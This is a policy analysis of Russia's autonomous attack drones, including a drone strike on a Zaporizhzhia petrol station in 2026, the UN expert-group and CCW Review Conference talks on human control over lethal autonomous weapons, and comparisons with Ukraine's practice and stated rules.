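The presence of civilians was easy to foresee because a city petrol station has customers in the daytime. A drone aimed at its propane tanks may also set off a much larger explosion than its warhead alone would cause. Even without knowing that an eight-year-old boy would be there, the official needed to expect civilians and judge whether the harm to them would be excessive compared with the military gain. He could have reduced the danger by choosing an hour when the station was closed or nearly empty. None of the accounts mentions a function that would make the drone abort its attack if it detected people.

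The software's errors were harder to learn about. The official needed to know how often it missed a tank or mistook something else for one, what it did when it found nothing, and how well the drone avoided buildings. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But a drone without a transmitter can't send back data on what it detected or why it crashed, so its users learn little from a failed attack unless another drone watches it or someone posts pictures of the wreck. An official who relied on these combat tests might know that some drones had reached their stations but not what happened to the others. He would have learned more from tests on a range, where engineers can recover the drone and read its log.

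He also had to consider the risk from the whole group, because a failure rate that seems acceptable for one drone can make an accident somewhere in the city much more likely when several are sent. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one drone in ten goes astray. If an official sends six and their errors are independent, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one goes astray.

The official probably couldn't stop the drone once it was in the air, so his last chance to prevent the attack was before launch. He could still have limited further harm, because Meduza says Russia launched the drones in waves, and someone could have held back the next wave after a strike on civilians. Ukrainian officials announced the casualties within hours. Three days later, a Russian drone hit another petrol station in the city, killing one person and burning the station down, according to Censor.net's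 *Окупанти атакували АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). It isn't clear whether that drone was autonomous.

Russia's papers also hold developers responsible for their own decisions. The developers of this drone's software reportedly trained it on propane tanks and petrol stations. This counts as a limit on the type of target, but it directed the drone towards places where civilians were likely to be.

The rule is hard to enforce. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments reported by Euromaidan Press, the 50th Varyag brigade is the main user of the autonomous Molniya, operating alongside a unit called Rubicon, but the assessments do not link either unit to this flight. The rule also sets no threshold for "adequate" knowledge, so an official could claim that the manufacturer's assurance that the software worked was enough.

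### The four questions

If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station as the target. The software was probably meant to select the exact object to hit, but the drone may have hit the building before the software had selected anything.

The drone had no antenna, so nobody on the Russian side could have stopped the attack after launch. Ukrainian crews could only try to shoot it down. Euromaidan Press reported the crews' first confirmed success against the autonomous version on 9 July.

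The stored route and the list of target types limited what the drone could attack, and its battery limited how far it could fly. There is no public evidence that a boundary confined it to the area around the petrol station. The city has several petrol stations, so without such a boundary, a drone that missed its intended one might have continued to the next.

The officer who assigned the mission is not publicly known.

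## Russia in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, September to November 2026

On 31 August 2026, a week after *The New York Times* published Ukraine's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the GGE opened its last session in Geneva. States had given it three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning passages that a later treaty or non-binding code could use. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a single draft since 2024. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states supported negotiations a year later. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

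### What the draft required of people

In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In its 2025 paper, Russia had objected to almost the same phrase.

The July version went into more detail in its paragraph 36, which Bonnie Docherty summarised for the GGE on 1 September in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It had four main parts:

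- a responsible chain of command, so that a human could assess whether the weapon's use complied with the law and with ethical considerations;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human could change the target and the mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Russia's list of means of control already included deactivation and most of these limits. The third part was harder to reconcile with Russia's position, because its papers also allow an undefined "upper-level control system" to change how a weapon operates. If that system can be software, the draft would have prohibited it from choosing a new target.

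The July draft had already dropped a strict rule from the December 2025 version. According to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the December version allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A petrol station can become a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location, so the rule would have prohibited sending an autonomous drone to the one in Zaporizhzhia even if soldiers were refuelling there. The ICRC wanted the rule restored but did not say which states had opposed it.

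In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing, among other matters, so some cuts were made before the final day. South Korea, France and Canada said they could accept the text as it stood, while Switzerland and Belgium warned against weakening it further. Russia's delegate called the draft "another step in the right direction" that still needed "fine-tuning", according to the automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The American delegate said the main remaining task was to ensure that the text stated the law correctly. In den Bosch moved discussion of the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening.

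### The last day of drafting

*The Washington Post* gave the fullest account of what happened next, citing documents and three unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, Russian and American diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The group adopted the report early on 5 September, but the official date is the 4th because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting overrun its deadline.

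The table compares the drafts with the final report, as participants and the *Post* describe them.

| Subject | Drafts before the final day | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Checking targets | A human can assess compliance through the chain of command | No duty to review targets identified by AI, according to the *Post*; a general requirement of human control and judgement remains |
| How the weapon behaves | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of the four terms; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
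| Ethics | Part of the human assessment | No mention |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Design and development | Mentioned | No mention |

There is good evidence that Russia helped make these cuts. Human Rights Watch names both Russia and the United States, and Russia had objected to all four terms in the second row in its 2025 paper. Austria complained the following week about "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had brought at the last minute. But these accounts don't show which of the two delegations asked for which change.

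The evidence for the most serious cut, removing the check on targets, is weaker. The Insider also reported it but relied on the *Post*, and Human Rights Watch does not include it in its own list of cuts. The closest provision in Docherty's summary is the one on the chain of command, but an officer could assess compliance with the law before launch without looking at each target the software later finds. The *Post* may have overstated that provision or been describing a different sentence in the draft.

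The difference would determine whether some weapons could be used. Suppose a planner sends a drone with no radio to search four square kilometres for howitzers. If a person must review each target the software identifies, the planner can't use the drone, because it can't send anyone a picture. If the planner only has to assess the mission as a whole, he can argue that he did so when he set the area and the type of target. The first requirement would prohibit V2Us without modems, but Russia could try to defend their use under the second.

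A change of word order may also matter. Docherty had asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but on the last afternoon Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". The chair seems to have used the same order when he presented the report a week later. Read strictly, that phrase requires only the judgment to be human, which would leave room for Russia's "upper-level control system". The delegate's and chair's words come from automatic transcripts, though, and Human Rights Watch describes the final text as requiring "human control and judgment".

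### A broader definition than Russia's

Russia did not get everything it wanted, as the report describes a LAWS much more broadly than Russia's own definition, which excludes ordnance and any weapon with an operator involved. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead starts from whether the weapon and its technology can together find, choose and attack a target.

In den Bosch said in a UN-transcribed session on the afternoon of 4 September that the definition depended on what a weapon could do, not on the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. He also said that when a weapon receives a list of targets in advance, the people planning the attack have made the choice if they picked out a particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles. The definition does cover a weapon that is given only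 a class of targets and decides which objects in that class to attack.

By that reading, a V2U that searches for anything resembling a stored picture of a tank is a LAWS, and so is a Geran-2 sent to attack whichever radar it detects first. A Lancet able to attack without confirmation would also count, even if its operators always confirmed the target. Russia could reply that this is only a working definition, and that the chair spoke before the final evening's changes. But no delegation disputed his explanation when he invited comments.

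The following week Russia welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. But its delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. He said that human control was an important element in complying with the law and that states should decide its specific forms for themselves. Russia wanted the GGE to continue as "a forum for discussions". Austria argued at the same meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

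### The General Assembly vote

In October the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, 163 states voted in favour. Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

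Russia's vote was expected, as it had opposed the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it also voted against ten individual paragraphs and abstained on the others put to a separate vote, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but it can't change the CCW, where Russia alone could block a decision.

### The dispute over observers

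The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. Six hours later its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve what he called a "procedural impasse". Russia's representative told the conference it could count on his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

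Campaigners suggested that Russia was trying to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said that a handful of governments must not hold the future hostage. Observers cannot vote, but they can raise awkward cases during the talks and tell the public what happened. Human Rights Watch, an observer, published an account of the September cuts within days.

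That makes the campaigners' explanation a plausible account of the dispute over observers. It explains Russia's opposition to a treaty less well, because that opposition dates from at least 2018, years before the V2U or the autonomous Molniya. Russia may also have had other reasons to keep the European Union out of the debate. AFP quotes no Russian reply to the accusation.

The conference eventually got to work. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reported that on the last day Egypt protested loudly that several states outside the CCW had been unable to take part in the negotiations. It is unclear whether Russia's objection caused their exclusion.

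### Vorontsov's and Kozyulin's arguments

Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, gave Russia's position at the conference. Kommersant, quoting TASS, reports that he said existing international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no "modernisation or adaptation". He proposed three subjects for further work: agreeing on terms, analysing how existing law applies to these weapons, and ensuring human control over them.

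The claim that the law needs no adaptation seems premature if, as the programme implies, states still have to work out how the law applies. Vorontsov could answer that courts often have to interpret a law without changing it. Human control is the more difficult item because Russia wants states to discuss it together but insists that each may choose its own forms of control. The discussion could therefore produce a list of options that no state has to use.

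Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Russia opposes premature new bans on autonomous weapons, not all rules for them. He said humanitarian law already binds armies, however automated the weapon, and warned that restrictions meant for "killer robots" could also cover highly automated weapons that armies already have. He argued that states should therefore agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for signing a convention whose contents nobody has settled. He cited the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty as a warning, saying that states had adopted it hastily under public pressure and that it had changed little in practice.

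His concern about existing weapons is reasonable, because In den Bosch's explanation would cover some that armies have long had, such as Israel's radar-seeking Harpy. A state that relies on such weapons has an interest in knowing whether a treaty would ban them, restrict them or leave them alone.

The argument for settling definitions first weakened in September, when the GGE agreed on a working definition with Russia's consent. Negotiators could have refined it while they drafted the rules, as they do for most treaties. Under the consensus rule, a state that insists on a final definition first can also postpone the rules indefinitely by rejecting each definition. Kozyulin's example of the Arms Trade Treaty can also be used against Russia, which never joined it.

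### The mandate to 2028

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a treaty within a year. *The Guardian* reported that more than 100 states favoured new law. It listed Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one, although China and Iran had abstained in New York.

Other states also resisted a binding agreement or strict limits. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, and Israel opposed strict limits. *The Guardian* lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. Türkiye had said in September that the GGE's work should not serve as a step towards a binding one.

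Unnamed diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The published accounts do not quote the amendments Russia demanded, so outsiders can't judge whether they were serious proposals or delaying tactics.

The conference ended on 21 November. It told states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, with work continuing until 2028, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. This is slightly more than the "forum for discussions" Russia had asked for in September. Because the mandate requires consensus, Russia can still block any text, binding or not, for another two years.

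Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant step but said it fell short of the Secretary-General's expectations, according to LB.ua. The campaign Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate set no clear path to a binding agreement. Docherty said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

### Silence about Ukraine

Russia's statements in the September transcripts and Vorontsov's remarks quoted in Kommersant are about autonomous weapons in general. None mentions the V2U, the Molniya, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia or any other Russian attack in Ukraine. The Foreign Ministry did not respond when *The Washington Post* asked about the September changes. Kommersant itself says that armies have used weapons with AI in Ukraine and in the conflicts around Iran and Gaza, but does not say whose weapons they were.

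Other delegations spoke more directly about the present. Brazil's told the conference that armies were already using and improving these weapons. Vorontsov maintains that existing law is sufficient. Russia could have supported this claim by explaining how it had applied that law to one of its own drones: who reviewed the software, what errors they found and what limits they set. He gave no such example in the remarks that Kommersant published.

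## Competing explanations of Russian practice

In November 2026 Russia still told other states that human control mattered, although Ukrainian investigators had by then reported Russian drones that could not receive commands. This has four common explanations. Russia may be contradicting itself, or it may be keeping to a standard so permissive that almost any weapon meets it. It may keep operators only where software is still too poor to replace them. Or the war may be pushing Russia towards autonomy, as it would any army. The first two explanations concern whether Russia's weapons match its statements and the other two concern why the weapons developed as they did, so more than one can be true.

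### Does Russia contradict itself?

Russia is contradicting itself only if some of its weapons violate a commitment it has made. The most likely examples are the later V2U drones, which had no modem, and the Molniya, which had no antenna. Neither drone seems to have allowed the intervention that Russia's papers call for. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, said of the change, "Machines are making decisions to strike" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*).

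But this evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns a few types of weapon. An operator chose or confirmed the target in most of the Russian attacks that outsiders can reconstruct. Russia's silence about these drones at the UN also supports the explanation, but only weakly, because armies at war seldom discuss how their new weapons work.

Gerald Mako accuses Russia of a different contradiction. Writing for the Lieber Institute in April 2026, he found it ironic that Russia insists on human responsibility under the law but flagrantly disregards that law in Ukraine. He thought machine vision helped Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander still made the final decision to attack. After the strike in Zaporizhzhia three months later, that no longer seems true of every Russian drone. The attacks on civilians in Kherson support his charge of hypocrisy, but operators controlled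 those drones.

### A standard that is hard to breach

If Russia's standard is permissive, almost every launch should involve an official, a plan and some preset limits, and clear breaches should be rare. Mako also supports this explanation, since he considers the use of machine vision consistent with Russia's insistence on upper-level oversight.

Russia's standard of human control could accommodate most of what happened in the Zaporizhzhia strike. According to the Ukrainian account, people picked the petrol station, loaded the route and decided which kinds of object the software would look for. Russia could call each of these choices a form of human control. Only the inability to stop the drone is hard to reconcile with Russia's papers, and Russia could reply that they list timely intervention as an optional means of control.

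This explanation is weak because it fits nearly everything. A weapon can comply with a loose rule even if nobody who designed or launched it had the rule in mind. Showing that the rule guides Russian behaviour would require evidence such as an order in which a commander shrank a weapon's search area because the Defence Ministry's 2022 Concept required it, but no such order is public.

### Great-power identity

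Russia's permissive standard also needs explaining, because a narrow definition alone could have protected its weapons. Anna Nadibaidze of the University of Southern Denmark reviewed Russia's papers and the audio recordings of its statements at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022. Most analysts thought that Russia opposed new rules because it was behind the United States and China in military AI and wanted to catch up without restrictions. Nadibaidze finds this explanation incomplete because, she argues, a state that believes it is losing a race has good reason to want limits on the leaders.

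Her own account starts from Russian leaders' view of their country as a great power. She identifies two beliefs that go with this view. One is multipolarity, the idea that the world has several centres of power and that none of them may set rules for the rest. The other is that Russia must take part in the world's decisions as an equal, especially with the United States.

Nadibaidze finds both beliefs in Russia's arguments about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Russia warned against a definition that would sort weapons into good and bad according to some states' political preferences. In 2021 its representative said that each state must decide for itself how to determine human control, because the state and its citizens bear full responsibility for these technologies. She compares the consensus rule of the CCW to Russia's veto in the UN Security Council, since both confirm Russia's status as a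 power that others cannot outvote.

She claims only that identity guided the Russian position alongside material interests, not that it caused the position. Her expectation that Russia would be very hard to move has held up well, and so has her attention to status. In March 2022 Russia stalled a GGE session over procedure, complaining that the European Union's restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position". In November 2026 it held up the Review Conference over the presence of observers, including the European Union.

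Nadibaidze's objection to the usual account is less convincing. A state that is behind may oppose limits because they would keep it behind, or because it expects its rivals to cheat. The United States and Israel also voted against negotiations in October 2026, and neither worries about American dominance. Identity therefore seems to explain why Russia argues in terms of sovereignty better than why it votes no. Nadibaidze studied what diplomats said, so her account doesn't explain why someone built a drone without a modem.

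Based on the same reading, she suggests that campaigners stress the danger of malfunction, hacking and escalation between nuclear powers, because Russian officials distrust humanitarian arguments and suspect that they hide other states' interests. Russia might listen more readily to an argument that treats it as a guarantor of global security.

### When is software good enough?

The third explanation is that Russia keeps human operators because its machines are unreliable, and will replace the operators as the machines improve. If this is correct, software will take over tasks in order of difficulty, first navigation, then the final dive, then the choice of target, and no rule will slow or stop this.

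Much of the record fits this explanation. Remote control of the Uran-9 worked badly, but nobody had software that could replace it. The Lancet's target lock seems to have disappeared after some embarrassing misses and returned within weeks. One specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to stay for at least the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 km alone may make an error and threaten civilians or its own side's troops.

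However, Russia appears to have removed the operator from some drones while their software still made many mistakes. This makes sense because a commander compares the software with a pilot whose signal a jammer is about to cut, rather than with a perfect pilot.

Ukrainian figures show how low that bar can be. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance on the final approach, raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, and a success can mean a hit within a "reasonable radius", so they may overstate the benefit.

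If software that also chooses the target succeeded only 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the army would need 3.3 drones for each success, half as many as with pilots whose signals are jammed. This calculation leaves out what the failed drones hit, so one that strikes an apartment building counts the same as one that lands in a field.

The third explanation is more plausible with this change. In this version, the operator is removed once software performs better than a pilot under jamming, which may happen long before the software is safe for people nearby. It still doesn't easily explain the V2U, whose maker removed the modem within a few months. The software may have improved that quickly, but the maker may also have removed the modem because Ukraine could detect or block it on the Ukrainian mobile network.

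There is no known case of Russia keeping a human operator on a weapon after the weapon's software had clearly outperformed the operator. Such a case would suggest that Russia was following a rule on human control.

### Comparing Russia with Ukraine

Jamming and the need for large numbers of weapons might push any army to rely more on autonomous weapons. Ukraine is a good test of this explanation because it fights on the same front and faces the same kind of jamming, but has a different government and takes a different position at the UN. If the pressure of war explains Russian practice, Ukrainian practice should be much the same.

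The war clearly requires large numbers of drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. Officials have confirmed plans for 10 million in 2026, or about 27,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine hits Russian Crimea targets with unmanned ship carrying FPV drones*. Building that many drones is easier than finding skilled pilots for them. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use a drone with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

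Both armies now use target lock routinely. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian FPV drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link, much as a locked Lancet would. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one Ukrainian firm sells a guidance module for only $50 to $100, and that the most widely used system can follow a vehicle moving at 80 km/h.

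In September 2026 the Ukrainian Defence Ministry announced that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* also describes the ministry's trials, in which each FPV drone had to fly 2 km and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away. The pilot then could not touch the controls until the drone hit. The tenfold rise may have started from a small base, since the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, says there are no reliable totals for either side but that such drones still seem to be a small percentage.

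Ukrainian software could once recognise objects from about 300 m. By the time of the CSIS study, its range averaged 1 km in combat and reached 2 km in good conditions. The Decoder lists infantry, tanks and artillery among the things the software can identify. A label such as "infantry" is risky if nobody checks it, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and they may look much like other soldiers from 1 km away.

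The two armies are harder to compare on how their drones choose targets. Beskrestnov puts both at an early stage of combat testing, but Nick Brown of Janes suggests that Ukraine's Hornet drone is further along. He told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and "use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them" (quoted by Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). His remark doesn't establish whether an operator confirms those targets. If none does, the Hornet chooses targets on its own, as Ukraine says Russia's V2U does.

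Ukraine's most explicit case is the claimed test of ten "Terminator" quadcopters near Bakhmut. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who described the test, supplied the technology but was not there. No video of the attack exists. Inshe TV, relaying *New Scientist*, reports that piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a truck, and that those involved concluded the quadcopters had hit them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry did not answer the magazine's questions. According to Fedorov, the drone that selected its own targets in Crimea was not in mass production.

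### What Ukraine says about human approval

Ukraine's stated rule is stricter than Russia's. In August 2026 its Defence Ministry said that AI helps identify targets but a human still makes the final decision to strike, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stage.

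The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rule is an internal instruction, but then the ministry could change it without public notice, as Russia could change its own. Kokhanovskyi says officials are already discussing a looser version with manufacturers, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom.

The ministry's wording may be loosening too. Hindustan Times reports that in September the ministry said a human makes the decision to use the technology. An officer who launches a drone into a search area has decided to use the technology, even if he never learns what it attacks. On that reading, the ministry would be requiring no more than Russia does when it makes the official who orders a mission responsible. But the newspaper was paraphrasing, and the ministry may have meant the decision to strike.

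| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock | Routine | Routine |
| Target recognition | Marks targets for Lancet operators; also guides the V2U and some Molniyas | Marks targets for operators; also guides the Hornet |
| Attacks on targets no human chose | Likely, on Ukrainian evidence | One claimed test and one drone in Crimea; possibly the Hornet |
| Stated rule | An official is responsible for the mission | A human makes the final decision to strike |
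| New treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed | In favour, or willing to accept one |

The armies have converged on the first two rows, and wartime pressure explains that well. On the third, Russia seems to have gone further, but there is more evidence about Russian drones than Ukrainian ones. Ukraine takes Russian drones apart and publishes what it finds, but it has much less reason to publicise Ukrainian drones that break its own stated rule. CSIS adds that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software, so a captured Ukrainian drone would reveal less than the unencrypted Russian computer did.

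The targets the software is trained to recognize may matter more than how independently it operates. Brown says the Hornet was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. Russian developers reportedly trained the Zaporizhzhia software on fuel tanks and petrol stations. Jamming does not explain this difference. The difference isn't absolute, since Hornets attack supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea, which may have civilian drivers.

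Mako calls Ukraine's use of AI "more restrained" and generally lawful, but he covers reconnaissance, demining and help with targeting, not drones that find and attack targets on their own. Operator approval may also give humans less control than Ukraine's rule suggests. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that a human in the loop is an illusion, a blunter version of Bode and Watts's warning about hurried approval.

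Wartime pressure leaves much of Russian practice unexplained. The pressure should be stronger on Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers and wants machines to replace them in direct combat, yet Ukraine has kept the stricter rule. Both armies can counter jamming with fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in control. Russia objected to "meaningful human control" before the full-scale war. Wartime pressure also cannot explain why operators with working links attacked cyclists in Kherson. A long ceasefire would be a better test, because wartime pressure would be a much weaker explanation if Russia kept building drones without receivers when nobody was jamming them.

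### How practice can set the standard

Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote the loitering munitions catalogue, argues that the way armies repeatedly use a weapon can determine how much human control others accept, even if no treaty mentions it. She calls such a shared idea of what is appropriate a norm, whether or not it is law. Her main example is air defence. Over several decades, armies gave their missile batteries more automatic functions, leaving operators to supervise and approve within seconds. Designers, instructors and crews made these choices one at a time. Nobody asked at a conference whether so small a human role was acceptable, and by the time diplomats discussed autonomous weapons, it looked normal.

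Diplomats can then reinforce the norm by leaving existing weapons out of the debate. Russia has tried to do this with highly automated systems, and other states also want to protect weapons they already have. A treaty that excluded existing weapons would take today's practice as its starting point.

In October 2023, target lock, seen as a green frame around a rocket launcher, was international news. Three years later, both armies treat the function as ordinary, and a Ukrainian ministry holds trials in which the pilot must let go of the controls. Soldiers have become used to attacks that nobody can cancel, although the law on cancelling an attack hasn't changed.

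On this argument, Russia doesn't have to get its way in the Geneva talks. If the talks continue until 2028 while drones like the V2U become common, their use may set a norm before negotiators agree on one. Ukraine would be helping to set the same norm, whatever it says about a treaty.

Repeated use doesn't always make a weapon acceptable. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed to prohibit its use. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia could likewise have strengthened the case for a treaty, and 163 states voted for negotiations three months later. Bode's argument works best for small changes that few people notice, such as most software updates to existing drones, and less well for weapons like gas that shocked people from the start.

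### One unit's drone and a state's legal view

A lawyer might object that none of this shows what Russia thinks the law allows. Soldiers improvise under fire, and a brigade may try out a drone that its ministry has never properly reviewed. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states, requires both general practice and a belief that the law permits or demands it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception tends to confirm the rule.

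Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts it never ordered. Russia can therefore be responsible for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia even if it never adopted the view that such a strike was lawful.

The objection is strong for a single strike but weaker for a weapon in regular use. Beskrestnov said in October 2026 that Ukraine was detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News. Even if he exaggerates, use on that scale is more than an experiment by a few soldiers. Somebody also decided to build the later V2Us without a modem, and made that decision well away from the front, with time to think. It may not have been the ministry, since volunteers and small firms design many Russian weapons and nobody has identified the V2U's developer. But a ministry that keeps accepting such drones has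 at least tolerated the decision.

Toleration does not amount to a legal claim. Russia hasn't publicly acknowledged that the V2U chooses its targets, and other states can hardly accept or reject a claim that Russia has not made. Vorontsov's statements in Geneva are better legal evidence of Russia's view than a brigade's attack on a petrol station. This problem doesn't affect Bode's argument, because crews can get used to a weapon even if no one has a view on whether it is lawful.

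One claimed test near Bakhmut doesn't make autonomous killing Ukraine's legal position, any more than one Molniya makes it Russia's. An unnamed unit carried out the test, and Kokhanovskyi says the ministry's ban prevented wider use. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone regiment that had no part in the test, told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in control. Ukraine has said publicly that a human must make the final decision, so the test, if it happened as claimed, departed from Ukraine's stated rule. Russia has never said that a human must choose each target, so a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't break any Russian commitment as long as someone can still stop it.
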